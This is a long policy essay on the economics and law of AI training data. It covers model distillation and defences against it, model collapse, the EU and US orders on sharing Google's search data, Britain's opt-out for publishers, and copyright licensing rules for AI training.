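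A developer that trains its model on the outputs of another company's model still has a good deal of control over what its own model says. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer users away from censored subjects. If so, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was using an American model to teach its own models habits that Anthropic would not have chosen.

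Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the government documents contain no instruction to use American models.

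These records are good evidence that the practice is widespread, since researchers had no obvious reason to invent it, but weak evidence of how much it has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The new defences may help settle the disagreement. If distillation from closed American models is the main cause, and the defences work as well as their makers say, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027.

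### Lost safeguards and the charge of hypocrisy

The developers' main public argument against copying is about safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published by an industry body whose members include the leading developers, warns that a copier can reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps people fix them, and its developer can train it to refuse requests from people who want to exploit them. If someone copies only the skill, the new model won't have those refusals. Anthropic adds that the danger multiplies if the copier releases the weights, because then nobody can withdraw the model.

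This is a good reason to worry about some copies, but the rules don't fit it well. OpenAI's policy forbids even a rival with excellent safeguards from training on its outputs, while a reckless company that built its model without distillation would not be breaking it. A rule written only for safety would depend on the new model's protections. It might even encourage distilling refusals, since a student model can learn those from examples too. The developers could answer that they can't inspect every customer's safeguards, so a general ban with exceptions by permission is the practical choice. That answer would be more convincing if they published the conditions for permission.

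They also argue that copying discourages investment. Suppose a leader spends €1 billion to develop a model and a copier gets 90 percent of the quality for €50 million. The copier can charge prices that would never repay the leader. If everyone expects this, nobody will want to spend the first billion. Patents and copyright exist for much the same reason. So far, though, the leaders have kept increasing their spending while others copied them, which suggests that a few months' head start is worth a lot.

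Critics reply that these companies trained their own models on other people's work, often without asking, and now forbid others to do the same to them. Pirated books, for example, helped to train Claude. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* reports with obvious amusement that Google describes the practice as theft of intellectual property.

Developers can distinguish distillation of their models from their own training on published work. A distiller has usually agreed to a contract, whereas many websites offered their pages to anyone. A distilled model also competes directly with its teacher, and American courts are less willing to excuse copying that produces a substitute. In 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used a legal publisher's notes to train a competing research tool, and Ross appealed. But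 authors say that machine-written books compete with theirs too, and Judge Chhabria took that argument seriously in the case against Meta. The distinction is therefore one of degree. A developer that thinks publishers should accept training on their work for the sake of progress needs a further reason why it shouldn't have to accept distillation of its own models.

### Whether anyone can enforce the terms

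Distillation is not illegal in itself. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all judged that the Chinese campaigns breached their terms of service, which makes them contract violations. The companies can close an account quickly, and OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Winning damages is much harder, because the developer has to identify who was behind the accounts, find a court with authority over them, and prove what it lost.

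Even then, the law may not support the developer. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that developers probably own little copyright in what their models write, and that a contract that tries to create similar rights could conflict with copyright law. It also questions whether courts should uphold terms that mainly suppress competition. A contract is weaker still against people who never signed it. If a researcher posts a million of Claude's answers online and Tarn downloads them, Anthropic has a complaint against the researcher, but whether it has one against Tarn is much less clear.

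As a result, the terms probably restrain companies like Tarn more than they restrain the companies that prompted them. Tarn has a European address, investors who will ask how it got its data, and customers who want it to have a clean legal record. A developer that is on another continent and uses false names has less to fear from a lawsuit.

Governments have mostly treated distillation as a dispute between the United States and China. In July 2026, American officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing specific. In September, American officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI wants stricter controls on chip exports and a law that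 would let the government identify and sanction foreign organisations that extract capabilities. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, agrees that policymakers should take the threat seriously.

Anthropic also cites distillation in defense of export controls. It argues that people who see Chinese models catching up may wrongly conclude that the controls have failed, when the progress came partly from American models. It adds, correctly, that large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips. But training on another model's answers takes fewer chips than discovering how to produce them, so distillation still makes the controls less effective.

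Such sanctions would not affect a newcomer in Berlin or Boston. It would still be bound by the leaders' terms, and neither OpenAI's proposal nor the talks in Chengdu would give it a right to use the outputs of the leaders' models.

### Open-weight teachers

A newcomer can avoid those terms by training on the outputs of a downloaded model. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions, and expressly allowed distillation. Alibaba's Qwen3 models and the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 came with the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Users can also read the full reasoning of all these models.

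Some open-weight licences are stricter. Meta's terms for Llama 3 forbade using the model's outputs to improve other language models. Meta has allowed this since Llama 3.1, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must start its name with "Llama". Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. Developers change licences between releases, so a newcomer should read the one for the exact version it plans to use.

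Unlike the provider of a paid service, the maker of a downloaded model can't later raise the price, close the user's account or hide the model's reasoning. Reflection used many open models to rewrite textbooks for Beam, and Nvidia, one of the world's richest companies, found Chinese models good enough to use for Nemotron. The availability of these models seriously weakens the paradox that Kapania and colleagues described. In 2024 a small firm that wanted a strong teacher model nearly always had to go to a large American company, but now it can choose a free one that is about three months behind the best.

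A newcomer that learns from open-weight models isn't fully independent. Most of the best ones come from a few Chinese developers, who could stop releasing them. If those developers do rely on Claude and GPT, a newcomer that learns from Kimi is learning indirectly from the American leaders, and better defences against distillation at Anthropic and OpenAI would eventually slow it down too. A student model built on the same base as its teacher may also pick up the teacher's hidden traits.

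The teacher's price hardly matters for Tarn, because checking the answers would cost far more than generating them. If Tarn wanted 50,000 worked answers of 2,000 tokens each, the 100 million tokens would cost €500 at €5 per million. If an engineer earning €60 an hour spent five minutes checking each answer, the checking would cost €250,000. Checking one answer in fifty would cost €5,000 but leave most mistakes in place. When generation is this cheap, developers that can check answers at low cost have the advantage. Practitioners told Kapania and colleagues that checking was a constant bottleneck and that their companies tended to put it off.

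### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a computer can do the checking. The model attempts a problem many times, a program tests each attempt, and the developer trains on the ones that pass. This doesn't require a stronger teacher. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance of getting at least one correct solution in n attempts is

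$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A model that solves a problem only 5 percent of the time has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. After training on such solutions, it succeeds more often and can move on to harder problems.

DeepSeek did something close to this with R1-Zero, an experimental model that it trained with reinforcement learning and no worked examples. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. But DeepSeek started from a very large model of its own, and it said in a later version of its paper that the web pages used to train that model contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It denied including them deliberately. When DeepSeek tried the same approach on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning helped much less than training on a stronger model's answers, as the earlier table shows. A newcomer therefore loses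 a lot by refusing to learn from a stronger model, unless it has the money to train a very large model itself.

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model little that is new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that their trained models mostly became more reliable at problems the original model could already solve given hundreds of tries. Distillation, by contrast, let student models solve problems they previously could not. Other researchers have since reported that longer training does produce new abilities, so the limit may be due more to short, cheap training runs than to the method itself.

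Tests can be wrong, too. If a test passes a fraction f of incorrect answers and every correct one, then the share of passing answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,f}$$

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Test passes 1% of wrong answers | Test passes 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 91% |
| 5% | 84% | 34% |

A sloppy test does little damage on easy problems but ruins the data on hard ones, which developers want most. Tarn could write a strict program to check whether a staircase has steps of a legal height, but it couldn't easily write one to decide whether turning a barn into a holiday flat counts as a change of use. It needs people or a teacher model for questions like that, so a newcomer is independent only on problems that have reliable tests.

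### Model collapse

Errors might build up when each generation of models learns from the output of the last. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, trained a new copy on that, and repeated the process. The text got worse with each generation. The ninth-generation model, given the start of a passage about medieval church towers, produced rambling text about jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

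A simple case shows why variety disappears. Say people's heights follow a bell curve with variance v, a measure of how spread out they are. We draw M heights, fit a new bell curve to them, draw M heights from that curve, and continue. With the standard method of fitting, the expected variance after t rounds is

$$v_t = v\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^{t}$$

With samples of ten, only 35 percent of the variance remains after ten rounds. Very tall and very short people are rare, so a small sample often misses them. The fitted curve then makes them rarer still, and later samples almost never include them. With samples of a million, the loss over ten rounds is negligible. But language contains many rare things, such as minor dialects and obscure building regulations, and even a huge dataset has only a few examples of each.

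This experiment replaced all the human text in every round, which no sensible developer would do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round, their models deteriorated only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept all the earlier data, real and synthetic, and added each generation's output to it. Quality stopped deteriorating in the language models, image models and models of molecules they tested.

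They also proved the point for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation's data replaces the last, the expected error grows in proportion to the number of generations n. If the data accumulates, the error is at most the original error multiplied by

$$1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

| Generations | Error if new data replaces old | Upper limit if data accumulates |
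|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

In the tenth generation, new data is only a tenth of the total, so its mistakes can shift the result by only about a tenth as much as they would if all the data were new. Because the error is measured in squares, their effect on it is about a hundredth as large.

Keeping old data doesn't remove every problem. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, if the synthetic data differs from the real data and nobody corrects for it. "Collapse" here means that improvement stops, whereas Shumailov and colleagues use the word for a progressive decline in quality. A limit on improvement would still be a problem for a company that wants the best model in the world.

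Developers can avoid much of this by filtering synthetic data and by testing answers wherever a program can check them. The leading models have kept improving while their developers used more synthetic data, so collapse is not a near-term threat to careful companies. The danger is greater for a newcomer that fills its dataset with unchecked output from one teacher model. It is also greater for small languages and unusual subjects, where there is little human text to keep the model from drifting and few people to notice what it has lost.

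### Text from before 2022

If human text protects against collapse, it should matter who has it. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, machine-written pages spread quickly across the web. Graphite, a marketing company, estimated from a sample that by November 2024 about half of new English-language articles were written mostly by AI. It relied on detection software, which makes mistakes, but few dispute that the share is large. Researchers compare older text to steel made before the first atomic tests, which scientists value for sensitive instruments because it contains no fallout.

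Burden, Chiodo and colleagues (2024) worry in *Legal Aspects of Access to Human-Generated Data and Other Essential Inputs for AI Training* that this favours whoever collected data early. Common Crawl's free archive removes most of that advantage for ordinary web pages. Early collectors keep an advantage mainly in material that was never in a public archive or has since disappeared, such as deleted forums and pages behind a login.

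Newer text could give the leaders a more durable advantage. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can keep records of what their own models write, or watermark it invisibly, as Google does with SynthID. They could then recognise and remove some of their own output when they crawl the web. A newcomer has to guess with a detector. Platforms that track how people type also have an advantage, since a post typed over ten minutes with several corrections was probably written by a person. Nobody outside these companies knows how much they use such signals to choose training data.

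Clean pages from 2019 don't contain the current building rules, so Tarn has to use recent documents for those. The official text is safe enough, but the explanations on builders' websites may be guesses generated by a chatbot.

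## Orders to share data and to let publishers refuse AI use

Competition authorities can make a dominant company share data that its rivals can't buy or produce themselves. They can also stop it from taking other people's work on terms that nobody can realistically refuse, or from buying a company that holds valuable data. Google has been the main target so far. The European Union and an American court have ordered it to share search records, and Britain has ordered it to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI.

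### Europe's order on search records

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets standing rules for the largest online platforms, known as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper that runs a search engine must give rival search engines its anonymised ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms. This rule has applied to Google since March 2024, and Google began offering a dataset the day before it took effect. According to PPC Land's analysis of the European Commission's decision on the matter, only one company had taken a licence, and it had acquired just a small sample.

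Google's privacy method made the dataset much less useful. It released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. Between 80 and 90 percent of the distinct queries in such a period are each typed by only one user, so the method removed nearly all distinct queries. Small search engines also need rare queries the most, because they almost never receive them.

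On 16 July 2026 the Commission spelled out what Google must offer instead.

| | Google's offer from 2024 | The Commission's order |
|---|---|---|
| Different queries removed by the main privacy filter | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals | Individual records, sent daily |
| Age of the data on arrival | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days, and otherwise as fresh as is feasible |
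| Location of the user | Country | Region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people |
| What users did | Clicks | Clicks and their order, viewing time, hovering, scrolling |
| Longest period of access | Three years | Five years |

The percentages are ranges because the Commission blacked out the exact figures. The records also cover what people do with AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI features in Google's search engine. The Commission considers the Gemini app another way to access Google Search, but it left the terms for sharing Gemini's records to later talks.

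Suppose a builder in Bavaria searches for "minimum stair width barn conversion". Under the order, Google first removes the account name, the internet address and the exact time. It then splits the query into words and checks that more than 50 signed-in users have used each one in a search. Software treats full names, street addresses and phone numbers as single units, so a name doesn't pass just because "John" and "Smith" are both common. Google also drops unusually long queries.

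Next, Google checks that at least 1,000 signed-in users searched that day in the same language, from the same region and on the same type of device. If there were fewer, it replaces the region with the country, and if the group is still too small, it deletes the record. It may link up to three closely related queries by the same person.

### Which chatbots qualify, and what they pay

Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines. The Commission disagreed, because a chatbot that looks things up relies on a component that crawls, indexes and ranks pages much as a search engine does. A chatbot's owner can therefore apply for the data if it has offered search in the EU for two years, or if it is less than two years old and has raised more than €50 million. It must also have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and pass an independent audit before it gets the data and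 every year afterwards.

ChatGPT, with a declared 159 million monthly users in the EU, easily meets the size test. Some Chinese developers may not qualify, because Google can refuse companies controlled by a country that poses a serious security or data protection risk. Tarn cannot qualify, because its product covers only building rules and a search engine has to cover any subject. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal commentary that otherwise finds much to praise, objects that the financial conditions will shut out technically excellent newcomers with little capital. The Commission accepts that some real newcomers will not qualify, but suggests that companies receiving the data could sell those newcomers better search results.

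The order also limits recipients' use of the records. Recipients can use them to rank pages, decide which sites to crawl and help a chatbot find sources for its answers. But the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers on the decision, rules out training general-purpose AI models on them. OpenAI, for example, could use the records to improve how ChatGPT searches, but not to train the next GPT. Auditors may find it hard to check compliance, because recipients are still allowed to train retrieval models on the data, and some of those are built from language models.

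Google used to set the price by what it thought the data was worth. A full European dataset cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million a quarter, depending on the buyer's revenue. The Commission bases the price on the cost of sharing:

$$\text{price} = C + rK$$

C is the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, K is the capital Google needs to do this, and r is a return no higher than Google's parent company's average cost of capital. The cost of building and running Google Search doesn't count. Google may add a margin for very large recipients, such as those worth at least €75 billion, which would probably include OpenAI.

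Recipients split the set-up costs equally, and Google fixes each share by counting the companies that have started an audit or qualified within the first six months. If the costs were €30 million and ten companies had done so by then, each would pay €3 million. With only three, each would pay €10 million, and so would any company that joined later. The price could therefore stay high for years if companies hesitate at first.

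Google must start sharing data in January 2027. Wolters Kluwer points out that a price based on cost gives Google little reason to seek customers and a strong incentive to delay, and that nobody gets temporary access while the price is being settled. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google sued the Commission in late September and asked the court to suspend the order while the case is pending, which would delay the January start.

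### Google's privacy objection

Google says the order would make it share people's search history "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). It also complains that users would neither know about the sharing nor consent to it (Euronews, 2026, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*).

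Part of the dispute is legal. Google argues that nobody should be able to trace the data to a person once it leaves Google's computers, whatever the recipient has promised. The Commission wants Google to alter the data until little risk remains, and then relies on contracts and audits to reduce that risk further. Recipients must keep the records apart from their other data, must not try to identify anyone, and must delete everything after 13 months. The Commission also reads the rule as protecting only the person who searches, so if someone looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, his name can stay in the record.

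Google and the Commission also disagree about the evidence on whether users could be identified. In April 2026 Google told journalists that its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries to named people under the Commission's draft rules. The Commission replied that Google had picked unusually revealing queries and tested them without any of the required safeguards. It said Google had not shown that an attacker could find a chosen person, or identify random users or large numbers of them. The Commission's own experts tried to work out which queries came from the same user. They were right as little as 10 percent of the time for queries on similar topics in a group of 1,000. They did better with nearly identical queries, and Google found that they had reported a success rate of 20 percent in one test when the actual rate was about 50 percent.

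Google's two-hour test was also run on an earlier draft with weaker protections. The Commission has since raised the minimum group size from 50 users to 1,000 and removed exact times, which an attacker could have matched with other records. Wolters Kluwer considers this real progress but doubts that it meets the standard of EU privacy law. A query made up entirely of common words can still be unique, for example if it mentions an illness, a village and a job.

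The Commission's answer is convincing on mass identification. It is weaker on a dishonest employee who already knows something about one person, because a penalty for breaking a contract doesn't make a leaked search private again. The number of objections in the public consultation is weak evidence either way, because Google contacted more than 60 outside groups and individuals about the consultation and confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part.

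### Who gains from the search records

The order addresses market power that comes from having more users. The Commission argues that Google's chatbots are better than ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant at finding web pages because Google has learned from so many searches. With the new records, a rival could see which pages people open that its own index lacks, and which results satisfy people who ask unusual questions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) also predicts that sharing will lower the barriers created by Google's scale, and recommends the plan as a model for other countries.

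Nobody has used the new dataset yet, so its effect is unknown. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's records might barely change Bing's market share, but Bing already has years of its own records. A company building its first search index, as OpenAI is doing, would have more to gain.

Search records are also only part of the data developers use. The order does not cover books, YouTube videos, private chats or practice tasks written by experts, and it bars recipients from using the records for the training that makes a general model capable. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three leading developers, are among the companies with the most to gain. The order could therefore make competition among the leading developers more equal without increasing their number. It also does not pay the people who typed the queries or give them a choice.

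### The American search remedies

After ruling that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, Judge Mehta ordered the company in September 2025 to help what he called qualified competitors. They can get a one-time copy of basic information about the pages in Google's index, along with records of how users interact with search results, but no advertising data. They can also buy search results from Google for a limited time.

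A qualified competitor must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in general search or search advertising. An AI company can therefore qualify if it offers a search product or plans to. OpenAI might gain more from buying search results than from getting the records, because it could use the results immediately but would need time to build a better index from the records.

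The American order requires Google to share data at marginal cost, much like the European one. It lets rivals see part of Google's index directly, while the Commission expects them to work out what their own indexes are missing from records of which pages people visit. The European records stay more current because they arrive every day, whereas a single copy of an index soon goes out of date.

PPC Land reports that Google filed its appeal in January 2026 and was still pursuing it at the end of the summer. The remedies are meant to last six years. If the appeal succeeds, or a court suspends the sharing until the appeal ends, AI companies may have built their own indexes or found other suppliers before they receive any of the data.

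### Britain's opt-out for publishers

Google uses one crawler for both its search engine and its AI, which gives it power over publishers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) addressed this on 3 June 2026 by imposing rules that let publishers withhold their pages from AI features such as AI Overviews, and from the training of the models behind them, while staying in the ordinary search results. Google may not lower a site's ranking for opting out. The CMA set most of the rules to take effect in December 2026 and gave Google until March 2027 to let publishers opt out page by page.

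Page-by-page control matters to a newspaper that wants its sports results to appear everywhere but hopes to sell its investigations. Google said this control would be costly and could confuse users. The CMA found no evidence that it would require more crawling, and noted that Google already offers similarly detailed control for other purposes.

The CMA also included the fine-tuning of Google's search models. Its first proposal had left this out, and publishers warned that Google could then have trained search models on pages that it was not allowed to quote. Other gaps remain:

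- Google doesn't have to remove pages that its models have already learned from.
- It may still use opted-out pages that appear in open datasets, since anyone can use those.
- The rules cover only what Google shows to users in Britain, although publishers from any country benefit.

Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler and check for themselves that it was not visiting their sites. The CMA decided that separate crawlers would cost much more than better controls, partly because every website would have to serve the extra traffic. Publishers will therefore depend on Google's reports and the CMA's checks to know whether Google has respected their choice.

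The most common criticism is that the rules don't make Google pay. Digiday's *Google’s forced AI opt out* reports that the CMA put off any rule on fair payment for at least a year, and that Google has said it will never pay for training. Impress and the Independent Media Association, which represent independent publishers, called the delay "not only disappointing but dangerous", because some of their members get up to 90 percent of their visitors from search.

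Publishers gain less from the right to refuse if they bargain separately than if they bargain together. As an invented example, suppose 20 newspapers cover the same events, and their articles together add €100 million a year to the value of Google's AI answers. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can use the other 19 and might lose only €1 million, so it would pay that newspaper at most €1 million. The 20 newspapers would therefore get at most €20 million in total if they bargained separately. A publisher with unique material could ask for much more. Publishers also told the CMA that they may not dare to leave AI Overviews, because these now appear so prominently at the top of the page.

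The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers in negotiations, and says it will bring forward work on payment if that doesn't happen. New deals between Google and British publishers would be the clearest sign that the opt-out has strengthened publishers' position. If few publishers opt out and Google signs no new deals, that would show the critics were right.

In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into the same conduct. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI on unfair terms, and the CMA was still following the case in May 2026. In the United States, Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in September 2025. It argues that Google makes publishers supply articles for AI summaries as a condition of appearing in search. A ruling for Penske could give publishers damages for past use, which the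 British rules don't.

### Mergers and partnerships that carry data

Orders to share data come after a company has built up its data, but regulators can intervene earlier through merger review. In 2020, the European Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, on condition that Google keep Europeans' health data out of its advertising business for ten years. Such a condition works only if the regulator correctly predicts how the buyer will want to use the data, and in 2020 the obvious worry was advertising.

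AI companies often work together without merging. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They warned that such deals could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others can't get, make it harder for the developers to change suppliers, and affect rivals' access to computing power and engineers. The staff described these risks without accusing anyone of breaking the law. They wrote more about computing power and confidential plans than about training data, though knowing how a partner builds its datasets is also valuable to a cloud company.

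Authorities may struggle to review these deals. The CMA examined all three partnerships and decided none counted as a merger under its rules. The 49 percent stake Meta bought in Scale AI carried no voting rights, and American law doesn't require companies to notify the authorities before buying such shares. The authorities can still investigate afterwards, but by then the buyer may have seen the seller's data.

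Blocking the Scale deal would probably have made little difference to rivals' access to data, since they soon found other suppliers. Merger review would do more good where the seller owns data that nobody can replace, such as a unique archive of medical images or the main source of legal case notes. An authority would have to ask what rivals could use instead, because it can't tell that from a dataset's size. Merger review also doesn't apply to data that a company has gathered through its own products, which accounts for most of the concern about Google.

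### Whether forced sharing discourages collection

Abbott and Marar, the Mercatus Center researchers who doubt that data is a barrier to entry, oppose general duties to share it. They argue that companies will collect less data, and take less care over it, if competitors can demand a copy. They would rather have authorities bring ordinary antitrust cases against particular abuses.

Suppose a developer could commission a set of expert medical tasks for €50 million. Before subtracting that cost, the tasks would add €80 million to its profits if only it could use them, but only €30 million if rivals could have them for the cost of copying. If it had to share the tasks, it would lose €20 million by commissioning them, so it wouldn't do so, and neither its customers nor its rivals would benefit.

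Search records are different because Google collects them while running a search engine that already makes money, and it would still want them for its own use after sharing them. The Commission also allows Google to charge more if it can show that its own use of the data doesn't cover the cost of collecting it. The objection is therefore much stronger against a duty to share expert tasks than against the European order.

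Recipients could also come to rely on Google's records and stop improving their own search engines. The five-year limit and the seven-day delay are partly meant to prevent this, and recipients are not allowed to use the data to copy Google's results systematically. Google still calls the order an expropriation of its intellectual property, because rivals could learn from the rankings its software produces, though they will not see the software itself.

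Under case-by-case enforcement, an authority has to prove harm before it interferes, which helps avoid rules against problems that may not exist. Judge Mehta refused to ban exclusive deals with publishers because the government had no evidence of any such deals. Supporters of standing rules reply that cases end after markets have settled. The US government sued Google in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got its remedies in September 2025, and the appeal has continued since. ChatGPT didn't exist when the case began, but hundreds of millions of people were using it by the time of the remedies.

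Standing rules have also been slow. If Google starts sharing useful records in January 2027, it will be doing so 34 months after its duty to share them began. For most of that time, the Commission was negotiating over a dataset that hardly anyone wanted. Under the European approach, the Commission did not have to prove an offence, and it can revise the terms as the technology changes without starting a new case. But if the court suspends the order, the European rule will have taken at least as long to help rivals as many antitrust cases do.

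## Paying data suppliers, disclosing sources and building public datasets

The orders against Google apply to only one company and don't require payment to anyone for training data. Courts and legislators can also make every developer pay for the work it trains on, require developers to disclose their sources, or fund datasets that anyone can use. These measures can conflict. A fee that helps novelists may stop a start-up from training at all, and novelists earn nothing from a free public dataset.

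### Four rules for copyrighted work

A country can let developers train for free, let owners opt out, require a separate licence from each owner, or impose one licence at a set fee.

American courts came closest to allowing unpaid use of training data in June 2025, when two judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use. Neither ruling settled the law. Judge Chhabria, who decided the Meta case, stressed that his decision affected only the thirteen authors who had sued.

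In September 2026 Ross Intelligence lost the first US appeal on AI training, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. A contractor had written about 25,000 practice memos to teach Ross's search engine which passages of case law answer a question. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points printed above each judgment on Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that copying them to build a direct competitor was not fair use.

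Ross could have written its questions from about ten million judgments that nobody owns. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reports that the court didn't accept convenience as an excuse. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), objects that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The ruling offers little guidance on chatbots, because Ross's system generated no text and only returned passages from judgments.

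The Ross case is more relevant to companies like Tarn. Suppose Tarn sold its product in the United States, paid someone to turn a publisher's commentary on building rules into training questions, and then sold answers to the publisher's customers. It would be doing almost what Ross did, and it might also be unable to buy permission. Ross had asked for a licence, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, while training its own AI search function on the same headnotes. Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, five years before it lost the appeal.

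In the European Union, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining (analysing large amounts of material by computer) unless the owner has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be in a form that software can read. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. Owners get paid only if they opt out and a developer then wants a licence.

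Opt-outs may do very little harm to developers of general-purpose models. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared small models trained with and without pages from websites that restrict AI crawlers. Leaving out those pages hardly changed the models' general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers made them worse at biomedical questions. Opt-outs may therefore harm specialist developers more, unless their field has good free sources.

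Individual licences give owners the most control, but people disagree about whether a real market for them exists. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a group representing copyright owners, told the New York court hearing the combined cases against OpenAI that there are "robust" licensing markets for AI training. The existence of a market matters because American fair use depends partly on whether copying harms the market for a work, and an owner who can sell training licences loses a fee each time a work is copied without one.

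The argument is partly circular, since developers have much less reason to buy licences if the law lets them train for free. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as harm. The Copyright Alliance can point to contracts that developers signed while the law was uncertain, but in some of them developers were also paying for fresh articles, the right to display text, or protection from a lawsuit. The prices of those contracts therefore don't measure what permission to train is worth by itself.

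The Delhi High Court has sided with developers on the cost of licensing. In a case that the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI, the court held that developing language models would become economically unviable if developers needed licences from many sources, as Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. The ruling was India's first on whether training infringes copyright, according to *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026).

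India's government proposed a way around that problem in December 2025. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) describes a compulsory licence covering every copyrighted work a developer has lawfully accessed. Owners could not refuse, and developers would pay a share of revenue to one central body, which would pass the money to owners who had registered their works. Developers would owe nothing until they launched a commercial product, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model*, although BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* notes that the plan also includes retrospective royalties. The proposal is far from becoming law. The committee behind it promised a second paper by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue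 by months* (2026) found no sign of it in October.

| Rule | Closest example | Can the owner refuse? | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | Judge Alsup's ruling on books that Anthropic had bought | No | The price of one copy |
| Opt-out | EU copyright law | Yes, by reserving the right | Nothing, unless a developer then buys a licence |
| Individual licence | The Ross ruling, for a competing product | Yes | Whatever the two sides agree |
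| Compulsory licence | India's 2025 proposal | No | A share of a common fund |

A compulsory licence would give owners an income but very little bargaining power. A newspaper could not keep its articles out of a chatbot's training data, however much it expected to lose as readers switched to the chatbot.

### One licence bill for two developers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opposes making developers license what they train on. It argues, in an article Techdirt republished as *California's A.B. 412* (2025), that only a few companies own large libraries or can afford enough licences, so a licensing requirement would protect big companies' profits for a generation. If so, requiring payment would strengthen data suppliers' bargaining position but leave them fewer developers to sell to.

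The size of this problem depends on how the law calculates the fee. Suppose a large developer has annual revenue of €10 billion and a small one has €10 million. The table compares a flat licence fee with a fee of 0.4 percent of revenue. The figures are invented.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €10 billion | €10 million |
| Same bill for each | €20 million (0.2% of revenue) | €20 million (200% of revenue) |
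| Fee of 0.4% of revenue | €40 million | €40,000 |

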